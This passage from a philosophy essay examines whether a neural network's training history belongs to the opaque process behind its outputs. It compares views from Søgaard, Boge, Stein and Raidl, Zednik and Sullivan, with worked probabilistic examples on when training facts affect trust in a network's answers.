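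Søgaard recognises a second opacity, about how the training data led to the parameters, and considers the training history crucial to it, so he doesn't hold the run-only view. Reaching that view from his argument requires the further claim that the run is the only process whose opacity matters. An advocate of the inclusive view would reject this claim because she thinks A's output comes from a long process that includes the examples, B's comes from a random draw followed by a run, and the two processes share only their last stage.

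### Once the parameters are known

A second formal argument uses probability. In a deterministic network, the input and the parameters settle the output completely, so learning the history as well can't change its probability:

P(output | input, parameters, history) = P(output | input, parameters).

Statisticians say that the parameters *screen off* the history from the output. In the one-parameter model, y = wx, training on example A and then B gave w = 1, while the opposite order gave w = 2. Suppose a user knows the model was trained in one of these two orders and thinks both equally likely. For x = 3, she gives the outputs 3 and 6 a probability of ½ each. If she learns that A came first, the probability of 3 rises to 1. But if she first learns that w = 1, the probability of 3 is already 1, and learning the order tells her nothing more about the output.

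Now suppose that somebody chose w by rolling a die, and it came up 1. There were no examples and no loss to reduce, but for x = 3 the output is still 3. With only one parameter, a duplicate network is plausible, since one roll in six produces it. The user can change her account of how w came to be 1 and still predict the same output.

The argument needs some care with real systems, because a language model computes probabilities for the next word, and the software around it often picks a word at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish the model from the system that uses it. The parameters fix the probabilities rather than a single output, but once the parameters are known, the training history still adds no information about the output, as long as it has no separate influence on the random choice. A hardware fault can also change an output, but knowing about the training wouldn't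 usually help to predict that either.

A more important limit is that the equation describes an ideal reasoner, who knows the parameters and can calculate with them. Opacity is a problem for people with limited knowledge and time. Someone who uses a network over the internet usually can't see the parameters, so she has good reason to consult its history when guessing what it will do. Even someone who has the file may find it quicker to ask what the training photographs showed than to do billions of multiplications by hand.

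The equation is also an odd way to settle a question about opacity, because a person who faces an opaque process normally has the output already. She can read the 3 on her screen and doesn't need its probability. She may want to know whether 3 is close to the true value of y when x = 3, but the equation doesn't address that. If she learns that w came from a die, she will be just as sure that the model outputs 3, but she may well stop believing that 3 is a good prediction. Søgaard's argument leaves the same question open, since A and B give the same answers by the same calculations and we still have to decide whether to believe them.

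## The case for two separate kinds of opacity

Although Søgaard's argument about identical networks supports the run-only view, he thinks a network can be opaque in two ways. He compares them with two reasons a doctor might give for diagnosing cancer. She could point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer. The first reason is about this patient, and the second is about how she learned to make the diagnosis. She might be able to give either reason without the other.

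On the two-kinds view, someone may know why a network turns an input into an output without knowing how it got its parameters, or the reverse. Several philosophers have proposed similar pairs of opacities, but the pairs differ slightly.

### Three pairs of definitions

Søgaard calls a network *inference-opaque* if human experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. He calls it *training-opaque* if they can't say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. A network isn't opaque in either sense just because a beginner can't follow it, and explaining a single output isn't enough to make it transparent.

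Boge's *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* separates how a network learns from what it learns. *How-opacity* concerns the way training changes the network's function in response to data, and *what-opacity* concerns the features of the data that account for the network's success. Boge's main example of what-opacity is the Higgs classifier, which had apparently learned to use something in the momenta that serves the same purpose as the calculated masses.

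Stein and Raidl use *prediction opacity* to mean ignorance of which real-world patterns the trained function encodes. They use *learning opacity* to mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and what results, such as how fast the loss falls or what kind of minimum training reaches.

These three names don't all mark the same distinction, because some cases fall on different sides. Suppose a small network has two inputs, labelled only A and B, and outputs 1 whenever A is more than twice B. An expert can explain every output, so the network isn't inference-opaque. But if she doesn't know what A and B measure, she can't tell what pattern in the world the rule captures, so the network is prediction-opaque. Doboszewski and Elder mention a distinction by the philosopher Emily Sullivan that fits this case, between internal opacity, which concerns whether we have understood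 how the model works, and external opacity, which concerns how the model relates to the world. Søgaard restricts himself to internal opacity.

People can also find out what a network has learned without understanding its run. Boge describes a 2018 study by Chang and colleagues, *What is the Machine Learning?*, in which networks had to recognise simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical new particle. Chang and colleagues removed the information in a chosen physical quantity by reweighting the collisions until every value of it was equally common, then measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, removing the information about its mass alone left the network unable to pick out the collisions. For another, the network was reduced to guessing only after they also removed a quantity that reflects the angles at which the products fly apart. This showed which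 quantities the networks relied on, without anyone examining the weights.

The definitions also differ about training. Stein and Raidl point out that Søgaard considers only how the data led to the parameters, whereas they include everything that happens to the weights during training. A researcher who discovers why a network learns slowly has reduced its learning opacity, but the network remains training-opaque if she still can't say how the data gave any particular weight its value.

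Boge treats how-opacity and what-opacity as two dimensions of a single process, in which the network learns to approximate a function, so he doesn't strictly hold the two-kinds view. He calls them independent because researchers can study them using separate sets of variables. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured the information in a network's layers during training, using a method that didn't depend on the task. Chang and colleagues varied physical quantities and ignored how the network developed. These two studies show that one can investigate how a network learns separately from what it learns. To show that there are two kinds of opacity, one would also want a model with only how-opacity and another with only what-opacity.

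### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard's test provides such models. He wants to know which properties of neural networks are enough to make a model opaque, so he starts with a transparent model, adds one property and asks whether the result is opaque. Removing a property from a neural network wouldn't work as well, because the network might be opaque for several reasons at once and would then stay opaque after one of them was removed.

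One of his two starting points is a small *decision tree*, a set of nested if-then rules. His example tree outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. The other is *Naive Bayes*, which counts how often each feature occurs in each class and multiplies the resulting frequencies.

Suppose "good" occurs in 60 of 100 positive film reviews and 20 of 100 negative ones, while "boring" occurs in 5 positive and 25 negative ones. A new review contains both words. If we ignore all other words, Naive Bayes calculates 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for "positive" and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for "negative". If both kinds of review are equally common, the probability that this one is positive is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05), or 37.5 per cent. A reader can follow this calculation and can also see that the 0.6 is the share of positive reviews that contain "good". Counting the reviews in a different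 order would give the same result.

Søgaard tests five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity:

| Property | Enough to make the run opaque? | Enough to make the training opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs that don't change in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal quantities with no assigned meaning | No | No |
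| Incrementality: learning from one small batch after another | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference |

Continuity fails the test because small Naive Bayes models are easy to understand, even though they calculate with probabilities, which are continuous. Nonlinearity fails too, because people can understand decision trees and income taxes with thresholds, both of which are nonlinear. To test instrumentality, Søgaard adds a compound variable, mass, to a small decision tree. Mass is the product of volume and density, but including it makes the tree no harder to follow. He admits that a variable combining hundreds of inputs would be baffling, but he attributes that to size.

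Increasing a model's size can make its run opaque without making its training opaque. A Naive Bayes model with a vocabulary of a million words still gets each parameter from a simple count, so an expert can explain any of them. But she can't explain how the model classifies a very long review in which thousands of words each affect the result slightly. Søgaard argues that listing the most important words won't always help, because some problems have no solution that depends on only a few.

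He thinks a network with just two parameters can be the reverse of the large Naive Bayes model, with a run that is easy to follow and training that is not. A person can check its run by hand in a moment. But thousands or millions of examples may have changed each parameter, in a random order that engineers often don't record, and a different order might have led to different values. Together, the two examples are better evidence for two kinds of opacity than Boge's point about research methods.

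However, the small model y = wx casts doubt on the "yes" for incrementality. The order of its two examples mattered, yet its training was transparent to anyone with the table of updates, so incrementality alone isn't enough to make training opaque. Søgaard's two-parameter network is training-opaque either because nobody recorded the order of its examples or because there were too many updates to follow.

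If he replied that his definition is about inspecting the network, not its records, then the small Naive Bayes model would also be training-opaque, since nobody can tell from the number 0.6 which reviews were counted. He also says that how a network got its function is inaccessible without the training history but accessible with it. For someone who has the history, the only remaining obstacle is its length. The two opacities would then have similar causes, too many parameters in the run and too many updates in training, but a model could still have only one of them.

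### Can training be opaque to someone who sees all of it?

Duede and Kevin Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, call training transparent because people know the update rule and the code that carries it out. Stein and Raidl go further, saying that anyone with the learning algorithm, the settings, the data and the source code has a complete and exact description of how the weights develop, but they deny that having it amounts to understanding.

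Gradient descent gives some support to this denial. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, calls it the simplest optimisation method in deep learning that we don't yet understand. With a loss of ½aw², where a is the curvature, the method is easy to understand. The slope is aw, so each update multiplies w by 1 − (step size × a). If the step size is 0.5 and a = 1, w halves each time and approaches the minimum at zero. If a = 5, each update multiplies w by −1.5, so w jumps back and forth across zero and gets further away. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so this calculation is no longer enough to predict what will happen. Cohen argues that the traditional understanding is wrong for deep learning, but he proposes a way to fix it, so he doesn't regard the ignorance as permanent.

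Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

**Sensitivity to the starting weights.** In many natural systems, a tiny difference at the start grows until it dominates the outcome. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a simple model of an animal population, in which x is the size of one generation and 4x(1 − x) is the size of the next. After ten generations, x is about 0.53 if it started at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it started at 0.52.

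For neural networks, they focus on the range from which engineers draw the random starting weights. Kaiming He and colleagues found a task on which a network learned successfully with one choice of range but failed to converge with another. Glorot and Bengio found that test error differed by up to 12 per cent for one type of network. The range matters partly because units can saturate, which means that their input is so large that their output hardly responds to further changes. In the earlier network with sigmoid units, the slope for a weight included the factor σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). This is 0.25 when σ(h) = 0.5 but only 0.0099 when σ(h) = 0.99, so the same error changes the weight only about 1/25 as much. If many units start out saturated, learning may be very slow or fail.

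Stein and Raidl think the exact starting values matter less than the way engineers choose them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether the exact values matter. They made two copies of an image network, changed as little as one weight in one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed. When they made the change at the start of training, the copies reliably ended up at different low points of the loss, and averaging their parameters gave a network with a higher loss than either. The same change made just 0.5 per cent of the way through training had much less effect.

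But Kwok and colleagues trained their networks until they performed about equally well, so an engineer who wants to predict a network's accuracy may not need to worry about one starting weight. The experiment is more of a problem for someone who wants to know why training led to these parameters rather than others. She can read every update in the log of one training run, but she can't use that log to work out what would have happened from a slightly different start.

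A network's weights affect one another's updates through feedback, just as the number of predators affects how many prey survive and vice versa. Stein and Raidl suspect that this is why nobody has found a usable formula for how the individual weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers instead generalise from experiments, which brings in the usual weaknesses of statistics. They may design experiments that favour the result they hope for, and others then can't reproduce some of their findings.

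Feedback doesn't always rule out a formula, though. Consider a network with two weights, y = u × v × x, that learns from a single example with x = 1 and y = 1. The updates are

new u = u + step size × (1 − uv) × v,

new v = v + step size × (1 − uv) × u.

Each weight's change depends on the other weight, but if the steps are very small, we can work out where training ends without following the updates. In that case, u² and v² change at the same rate, 2uv(1 − uv), so u² − v² stays constant. Starting from u = 2 and v = −0.5, this difference is 3.75. Training ends when uv = 1, and the only solution it can reach from that starting point is u = 2 and v = 0.5.

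This is the smallest case of a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no thresholds or other nonlinear steps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can often solve the training of such networks exactly, given suitable starting weights and data. These networks also learn strong patterns before weak ones, much as ordinary networks often learn simpler functions first. The exact solutions don't carry over to realistic networks, but they show that feedback alone doesn't make training incomprehensible.

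A network has to respond to its data to learn anything. Stein and Raidl cite Zhang and colleagues, who varied how well the labels in an image collection matched the pictures and found that this changed how fast a network learned and how well it did on new images. The order of the data also matters. Hacohen and Weinshall varied how they ranked examples by difficulty and when they introduced them, and found that this affected both the speed of learning and the final performance.

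Even experts often can't foresee such effects. Stein and Raidl also consider whether sensitivity to data prevents researchers from finding explanations that apply to many networks, but they leave the question open because they know of no study that has tested it.

### Grokking and the chance of a theory

*Grokking* is perhaps the clearest example of training that surprised researchers even though they could look at every weight at every moment. A network fits its training examples but for a long time does badly on held-out ones. Then, well after training seems to have stopped helping, it rather suddenly gets the held-out examples right too. Power and colleagues described this in 2022. Stein and Raidl include grokking in a list of phenomena that are surprising on the orthodox view of training.

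*The Opacity of Descent* also discusses grokking and draws the stronger conclusion that researchers can't foresee what kind of minimum training will find and understand it only afterwards. Grokking does show that full access isn't enough to foresee the result, but it doesn't show that training must remain opaque, because opacity in Humphreys's sense can end.

This example may also be a poor guide to ordinary training. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that there is little evidence that many prominent phenomena of this kind occur in real applications. One example is enough to refute the claim that access guarantees understanding, but it doesn't show how often understanding fails.

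Simon and colleagues think a scientific theory of training is already emerging. They say that nothing about learning is hidden, and that the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Much of their apparent disagreement with Stein and Raidl is about wording. Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean a lack of access, which Stein and Raidl agree is not the problem. Both groups also agree that our present understanding is poor.

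They do disagree about what to expect. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing the three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. They suggest it may be unrealistic to hope to reduce opacity except by building interpretable systems from the start. But we may still come to understand the effects of a property we can't remove. Nobody can follow the molecules in a balloon, and they will never stop colliding, but a short equation relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas. Simon and colleagues hope for similar laws about averages and totals in large networks, and they consider a theory that tracks every weight almost hopeless.

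There is some evidence that such laws can help researchers predict how a network will learn. Calculations for infinitely wide networks showed that a network can learn in two ways, depending on how its weights and output are scaled. In one, the weights barely change, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output. In the other, the weights change a lot and the hidden units come to respond to different features of the data. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly changed, although the loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. So researchers can sometimes predict the general character of learning from how they set it up, which Stein and Raidl say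 is typically very difficult. Stein and Raidl also suggest that studying training on a coarser scale may help, which is hard to reconcile with their remark about a pipe dream.

### How long a record of training must be

Søgaard thinks training-opacity is harder to reduce than inference-opacity, partly because a summary of training must cover so much. For a network with n parameters that learns from m batches of data, he estimates that the summary must cover at least m × n² interactions, which he describes as the number of updates to the parameters.

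But there are only m × n such updates, since each batch changes each parameter once. The n² makes sense if we count possible influences instead. Every parameter's current value can affect every parameter's update, which gives n × n influences per batch. With gradient descent, the influence of one parameter on a second equals that of the second on the first, because a small rise in either changes the slope for the other by the same amount. That leaves n(n + 1)/2 different numbers, or 45 instead of 81 for the network with nine parameters.

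For larger networks, a full list of influences is much longer than a log of the updates. Søgaard says that m and n usually have six to eight digits. If both are one million, the log has 10¹² entries and takes up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The list of influences has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up about 4 million terabytes.

Someone who only wants to reconstruct the training needs far less than either. A computer can recalculate every update from the million starting values, the data, the code and the order of the batches, provided it also reproduces any other random choices and rounds numbers the same way. Kwok and colleagues relied on this kind of repeatability when they compared their copies. Such a record is complete but no easier to understand than the log.

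The number of influences also doesn't set a minimum length for a useful summary. If the network with weights u and v goes through 10,000 updates, there are 40,000 possible influences by Søgaard's count, but we can work out where training leads from the fact that u² − v² stays constant. We don't know whether anything similar is possible for a large network. Søgaard suggests predicting the final parameters from a few dozen general characteristics of the data, which would skip the intermediate steps, but he warns that this may not make the network transparent. His estimate shows that nobody will understand a large network's training by going through it influence by influence, but it doesn't show that the training can't be summarised.

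### What the distinction settles

Much of the disagreement about training disappears once people say which kind of opacity they mean. Søgaard can agree with the run-only view that an exact duplicate of a network is just as inference-opaque as the original, and with the inclusive view that the training history is crucial to explaining the parameters.

However, the distinction doesn't show that training and run are separate processes. An advocate of the inclusive view can say that the large Naive Bayes model and the two-parameter network each involve one long process, which is opaque during the run for the Naive Bayes model and during training for the network. A delivery is still one delivery if we can track the parcel only as far as the airport. On this account, the inclusive view and the two-kinds view agree about what a person knows and doesn't know, and differ only in whether they count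 one process or two.

There may be more than two kinds of opacity. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* distinguishes three things that can be opaque: the training data, the learning procedure and the finished model. The data can be opaque even when the procedure isn't. A company may keep the data secret, there may be too much to check, or engineers may have converted it into a format nobody can read. If a system learns on the open web, it may be practically impossible to work out later which data influenced it. Søgaard's training-opacity covers the link between the data and the parameters, so it doesn't distinguish someone who has never seen the data from someone who has all of it but can't see how it led to the result.

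Facchini and Termine also argue that opacity depends on who is asking and why. They think a molecular biologist who wants to predict cancer will probably be satisfied with a general description of what a system does, whereas a computer scientist checking its reliability may need the algorithms, the code and even the hardware. Having more names for opacity doesn't help either of them decide which kind to worry about.

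Suppose a hospital uses gradient descent to fit a formula for the dose of a drug, dose = a × body weight + b, and a nurse wants to use it for a child. She knows a and b and can do the calculation in her head, so applying the formula is transparent to her, but she doesn't know which patients the hospital used to fit it. Søgaard would say that the formula is transparent in its use and may be opaque in its training. That is correct, but she still has to decide whether to give the child the dose. If all the patients were adults, she has a reason to hesitate, and she can't learn that from a and b. The order in which the hospital used the patients' records is also part of the training, but it probably doesn't matter to her.

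## How background information makes a fact about training relevant

The nurse's doubt about the dose depends on what else she knows. A pharmacologist who knows from other studies that the same formula works at any age can still go ahead with the dose after learning that all the patients were adults.

The same goes for Humphreys's two readers of a proof, one of whom needs a step that the other finds trivial. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational relies on the step that if n² is even, so is n. Most mathematicians wouldn't justify it, but a beginner may doubt the whole proof until somebody points out that the square of an odd number is always odd. Humphreys didn't say why the readers differ, but the obvious explanation is what each already knows.

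### Who needs to know what

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Carlos Zednik applies Humphreys's definition to a system that a bank uses to assess loan applications. The system learned from earlier applicants' incomes, ages and addresses, and from whether they repaid their loans. It takes a new applicant's details and outputs a risk score.

Zednik argues that what people need to know about a system depends on their role. When a bank uses a system to score the risk of loan applicants, the teller who types in a date of birth has to know whether the year comes first. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that 0.794 means a high risk. Engineers who want to change the system need to know which internal variables lead from the inputs to the score, and a regulator needs to find out whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk. Earlier applicants may want to know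 which of their personal data the system learned from, and it doesn't matter to them whether the score is right.

Zednik says that for several of these people, transparency means "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned and operates. That makes the training data relevant to them, but nobody in his example needs to know the individual updates.

Zednik compares roles and sets aside differences in background knowledge between people in the same role. Those differences can matter just as much. Suppose two regulators learn that all the training data came from one city. If one knows that the city's largest employer closed during the years the data covers, and that unusually many borrowers fell behind on their payments as a result, she has a reason to distrust the scores of applicants who live elsewhere. Her colleague, who doesn't know about the closure, has less reason to distrust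 them.

### Relevance as a change in probability

Let H be a fact about a network's history, and let K be everything else that a person knows or assumes. H is relevant to whether an output is correct if

P(correct | output, K, H) ≠ P(correct | output, K).

H is relevant if learning it would make her more or less confident that the output is correct. The probabilities are those of a person with limited knowledge and time, so learning even a step in a proof can change them. Boge and Grünke already treat relevance as a relation to an agent and a time. K reflects both, since people know different things and learn more over time.

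Zednik retells a well-known story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, that shows how much K matters. An army trained a network to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. The network did well, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud.

Suppose an officer hears that the photographers took all the friendly pictures on a Monday and all the enemy ones on a Thursday. That may not worry her. If she remembers that Monday was sunny and Thursday overcast, it should worry her a lot. If she then learns that the engineers corrected the pictures for differences in light before training, she can relax again, at least about the weather. The fact about the two days becomes relevant and then irrelevant again as she learns more, while the network stays the same.

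Under this definition, a fact seems to stop being relevant as soon as someone learns it, because it is then part of K and can't change her probabilities any further. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The usual response is to ask how confident she would be if she didn't know the fact but knew everything else.

Another claim can also replace "correct". For example, an earlier loan applicant could ask which facts change the probability that the system learned from his address. Relevance therefore depends on the question as well as on the background knowledge K, so Zednik's regulator and bank teller can need different facts even if K is the same for both.

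### What the output is and whether it is true

For someone who knows the parameters and the input, the training history can't change the probability that the model y = wx outputs 3. But the definition above concerns the probability that 3 is *correct*, which depends on the world as well as the model.

Zednik distinguishes the function f that a system computes from the regularity f′ that holds between the corresponding things in the world. In the bank's case, f maps numbers for income and age to a number for risk, while f′ connects people's actual circumstances with whether they repay. Anyone with the parameters can compute f for any input, but the parameters don't determine f′.

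One can also put this as an argument, as Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, does for networks that make predictions:

1. What the input says about the target system is true.
2. The target system behaves in such a way that the network's function correctly leads from input information to output information.
3. So what the output says about the target system is true.

A user with all the parameters knows exactly which function the second premise is about. She still doesn't know whether the premise is true.

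The one-parameter model shows how the history can help her. Suppose she knows that w = 1 and believes that the true relation is either y = x or y = 2x, with equal probability. For x = 3, the model outputs 3, which is correct only if y = x. If somebody chose w by rolling a die, the probability that 3 is correct is ½, because the roll doesn't depend on the true relation. If instead an engineer set w to a measurement of y at x = 1, and such a measurement picks out the right relation nine times in ten, the probability is 0.9.

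The history matters here because the measurement that determined w is also evidence about the true relation. If she already knew that y = x, she could see that the model was right, and it wouldn't matter where w came from. So the history can tell her more about whether the output is correct if she knows only the parameters, but not if she also knows enough about the world.

In *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Durán doubts that she could make up for her ignorance of the world by examining the network more closely. He discusses heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer. The same photograph of a dog can yield one map for the answer "husky" and another for "transverse flute", and Durán argues that neither map gives any reason to prefer its answer. He thinks that evidence from inside an algorithm can't justify the algorithm's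 output without circular reasoning. If defenders of transparency add information about the context, he says, they have to admit that this outside information contributes more to the justification.

Durán is right that a heat map isn't enough by itself, but it can be useful. If a heat map of the tank network highlighted the clouds, the officer would have good reason to distrust the network, because she knows that clouds aren't a sign of enemy tanks. A fact about the run can be relevant in the same way as a fact about training, and its relevance depends just as much on background information.

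### Two networks and twenty photographs

An invented example with numbers shows how the relevance of training can almost disappear and then return. Suppose the officer has two networks, A and B, for telling enemy tanks from friendly ones. She assumes that each is either good, which means it is right about 90 per cent of photographs, or useless, which means it is right about 50 per cent. If p is her probability that a network is good, her trust in any one of its outputs is

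trust = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p).

Engineers trained A on tanks from both sides in all kinds of weather, so she gives it a 0.8 probability of being good. B's parameters were drawn at random, so she gives it a probability of 0.001, which is if anything too high. Her trust in an output is then 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 for A and 0.0009 + 0.4995 = 0.5004 for B, barely better than a coin toss. At this point, knowing how each network got its parameters makes a great difference to her trust.

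She now tests both networks on 20 photographs new to both, again taken in all kinds of weather, and both get all 20 right. If mistakes on different photographs are independent, the probability of this result is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, for a good network and 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, for a useless one. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds that a network is good by (0.9/0.5)²⁰, or roughly 127,000.

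For A, the odds rise from 4:1 to about 510,000:1, and her trust rises to 0.900. For B, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 128:1, and her trust rises to 0.897. The two histories differ as much as before, but the difference now changes her trust by only 0.003.

How much testing it takes to make the history irrelevant depends on how sceptical she was to begin with. If she had given B only one chance in a billion of being good, the same test with 20 photographs would have left her trust in it at almost exactly 0.5.

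Suppose instead that the 20 photographs were in A's training set and that A memorised them. It would get them right whether it was good or useless, so her trust in A stays at 0.82. B has no training set, so its 20 correct answers still count fully as evidence.

| What the officer knows | Trust in A (trained) | Trust in B (random) |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the parameters came from | 0.82 | 0.5004 |
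| Also 20 correct answers on photographs new to both | 0.900 | 0.897 |
| Also 20 correct answers on photographs that A memorised | 0.82 | 0.897 |

Oddly, in the last row she should trust the random network more than the trained one. Before the test, it hardly mattered whether those 20 photographs were in A's training set, but now she needs to know this to interpret the test result for A.

### When the two networks turn out to be identical

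Suppose the officer now compares the two files and finds that A and B have exactly the same architecture and parameters. This is the same case as Søgaard's duplicate, except that the question is now how much she should trust the model. Since A and B give the same answer to every photograph, she must trust them equally.

If every setting of the parameters was equally likely to come up in the random draw, the chance of drawing A's parameters was the same whether A is good or useless, so the match gives her no information about A. Her trust in A should therefore stay at 0.82, and her trust in B should move to that figure rather than somewhere in between. If she hasn't tested either network, her trust in B rises from 0.5004 to 0.82. If she has tested them on the photographs that A memorised, her trust in B falls from 0.897 to 0.82, because she now knows that B has the parameters of a network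 that had memorised the answers.

So facts about A's training can raise or lower her trust in B's output. But A's training is not part of the process that produced B's output, since nobody copied B from A or showed B a photograph before the test.

None of the authors discussed so far makes the argument that this example suggests:

1. Once the officer knows that A and B are identical, A's training history is relevant to whether B's output is correct.
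2. A's training is not an element of the process that produced B's output.
3. So a fact can be relevant to an output without being about an element of the process that produced it.
4. So the relevance of training to A's output doesn't by itself show that training is an element of the process that produced A's output.

Test results already support the third step, since they are relevant to an output that they didn't help to produce. An advocate of the inclusive view could reply that testing is a different activity from training. But she can't say this about the duplicate, because the same training record supports her trust in A and B equally. So the record's value as evidence can't be what makes training part of A's process.

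The example also shows that part of a model's own history can become irrelevant. The random draw determined B's parameters, but once the officer knows that B matches A, the draw no longer affects her trust in B. This is consistent with Humphreys's definition, which allows a process to have elements that aren't relevant. But someone who identified the process by what is relevant would leave out the draw, which is part of B's history, and include training that B never underwent.

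The best reply for the inclusive view is to decide what the process is on other grounds before asking which of its elements are relevant. On this reply, A's training is part of A's process because it caused A's parameters and consisted of runs with corrections added. It is not part of B's process, because B's parameters had no such cause, although it is evidence about both. Boge and Grünke's formula fits this reply well, because it covers only information about the process in question.

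An advocate of the inclusive view can add that training *explains* why A is accurate. If A is good, it is because the engineers trained it on suitable photographs, whereas B could be good only by luck, even though the officer has the same evidence for both. Someone who wants to know why a network's answers are right, not just whether they are, would miss something if she left out the training.

This reply protects the inclusive view from the argument, but its defenders can no longer use their most persuasive support, the fact that training data matter to a user's trust. They must rely instead on the causal or explanatory connection, and it is less clear that this connection makes training part of the process that leads to an output. A thermometer is accurate because somebody calibrated it, but few people would count the calibration as part of today's measurement. Humphreys points out that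 philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that its display is accurate.

Another solution is to drop the requirement that what a person doesn't know must belong to the process. In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo call an algorithm opaque to a person who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. If she doesn't know which images a face-recognition network learned from, they count its input as opaque to her, because what matters is how a user's picture is related to the training images. They call this opacity "external to the procedure". On their definition, A can be opaque to the officer because she doesn't know its training data, whether or not the training was part of the process.

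But their definition makes opacity very broad. Output opacity, as they define it, arises when an answer conflicts with what the user already believes, for example when she knows that two pictures show the same face and the network classifies them as different faces. An engineer who understood every detail of a faulty calculator would then find it opaque whenever it gave a wrong answer, because she would have no justification for believing the answer. It seems better to say that she understands the calculator perfectly and knows that its answer is wrong.

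### Which background matters

The probabilistic definition allows K to contain anything. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, is more specific about what people need to know, though she is interested in using a model to understand something in the world. In her view, the main obstacle to this understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, and the model's opacity matters much less.

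Her simplest case is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though the rule allowed coins to stay in mixed neighbourhoods. The procedure was completely transparent, but at first nobody had evidence that preferences about neighbours influence where people move, so the model could show only how segregation might arise, not how it actually does. Later surveys of residents' preferences supplied some of the missing evidence, which made the model more useful without any change to its rules.

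Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer in photographs of moles. Its link is strong because doctors know a great deal about how the look of a mole is related to cancer. Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 diseases, but its link is weaker. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it in routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will become ill. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, as well as on signs of disease.

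The network with the weakest link guesses people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan objects that the network also used grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with hormones.

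This last case shows how her account differs from the probabilistic one, since a user can have good reason to trust an output and still not understand why it is true. Suppose a user learns that the network's training pictures came from dating websites. The user may then be more confident in its answers about other dating profiles, since they resemble the training pictures, but should be less confident that the network reveals anything about hormones.

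Sullivan gives the individual steps of training little importance. She compares them to the moves of a single coin on Schelling's board, which nobody needs to follow to understand the result. But her examples often include facts about the training data. The skin-cancer network, for instance, learned mainly from pictures of white skin, and she says it is unreliable for other skin tones. A doctor with a dark-skinned patient would want to know this no matter how strong the general link between moles and cancer is. Her account therefore supports the relevance of the training data much more than the relevance of the individual steps.

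Beisbart objects that a strong link isn't enough for understanding. Scientists may have excellent evidence that a network tracks real correlations and still not know whether it contains an explanation. He describes weather networks by Weyn and colleagues that used almost no meteorology but forecast only slightly worse than a leading physical model. A forecaster could rely on such a network to predict a thunderstorm without learning why it will occur. Beisbart doesn't think opacity in Humphreys's sense is the main problem, because physicists often know that a simulation contains the right laws even when it is too complicated to follow.

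Beisbart also complains that Sullivan ignores explanations of how things actually happen, as opposed to how they possibly could. That is unfair, since she discusses such explanations for both segregation and disease and says that link uncertainty stands in their way. She could also answer that evidence of a correlation doesn't establish the link she means, which should connect the model with real causes or dependencies. Beisbart admits that Sullivan's definition isn't entirely clear on this. But he is right that people need to know that a network contains an explanation before they can ask whether that explanation is the true one. Boge likewise thinks that Sullivan's account "does not go far enough", because AI systems seem to have a dimension of opacity that other models lack.

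Knowing how researchers built and trained a network can help with this problem. Beisbart gives the example of a network by Lemos and colleagues that learned from the orbits of the planets. Its structure represented forces between pairs of bodies, and the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws. They then searched for a simple formula that matched the values inside the network and found Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they could recognise the law only by having supplied so much of the theory. An astronomer who trusted every orbit the network predicted would still have a reason to ask how the researchers had set it up.

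## Whether trust in an output rests on training or on testing

An astronomer who only wants accurate orbits may not care how researchers set up their network if she has good evidence that the network is accurate. Whether such evidence is enough depends on what makes a belief justified. One well-known answer, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs.

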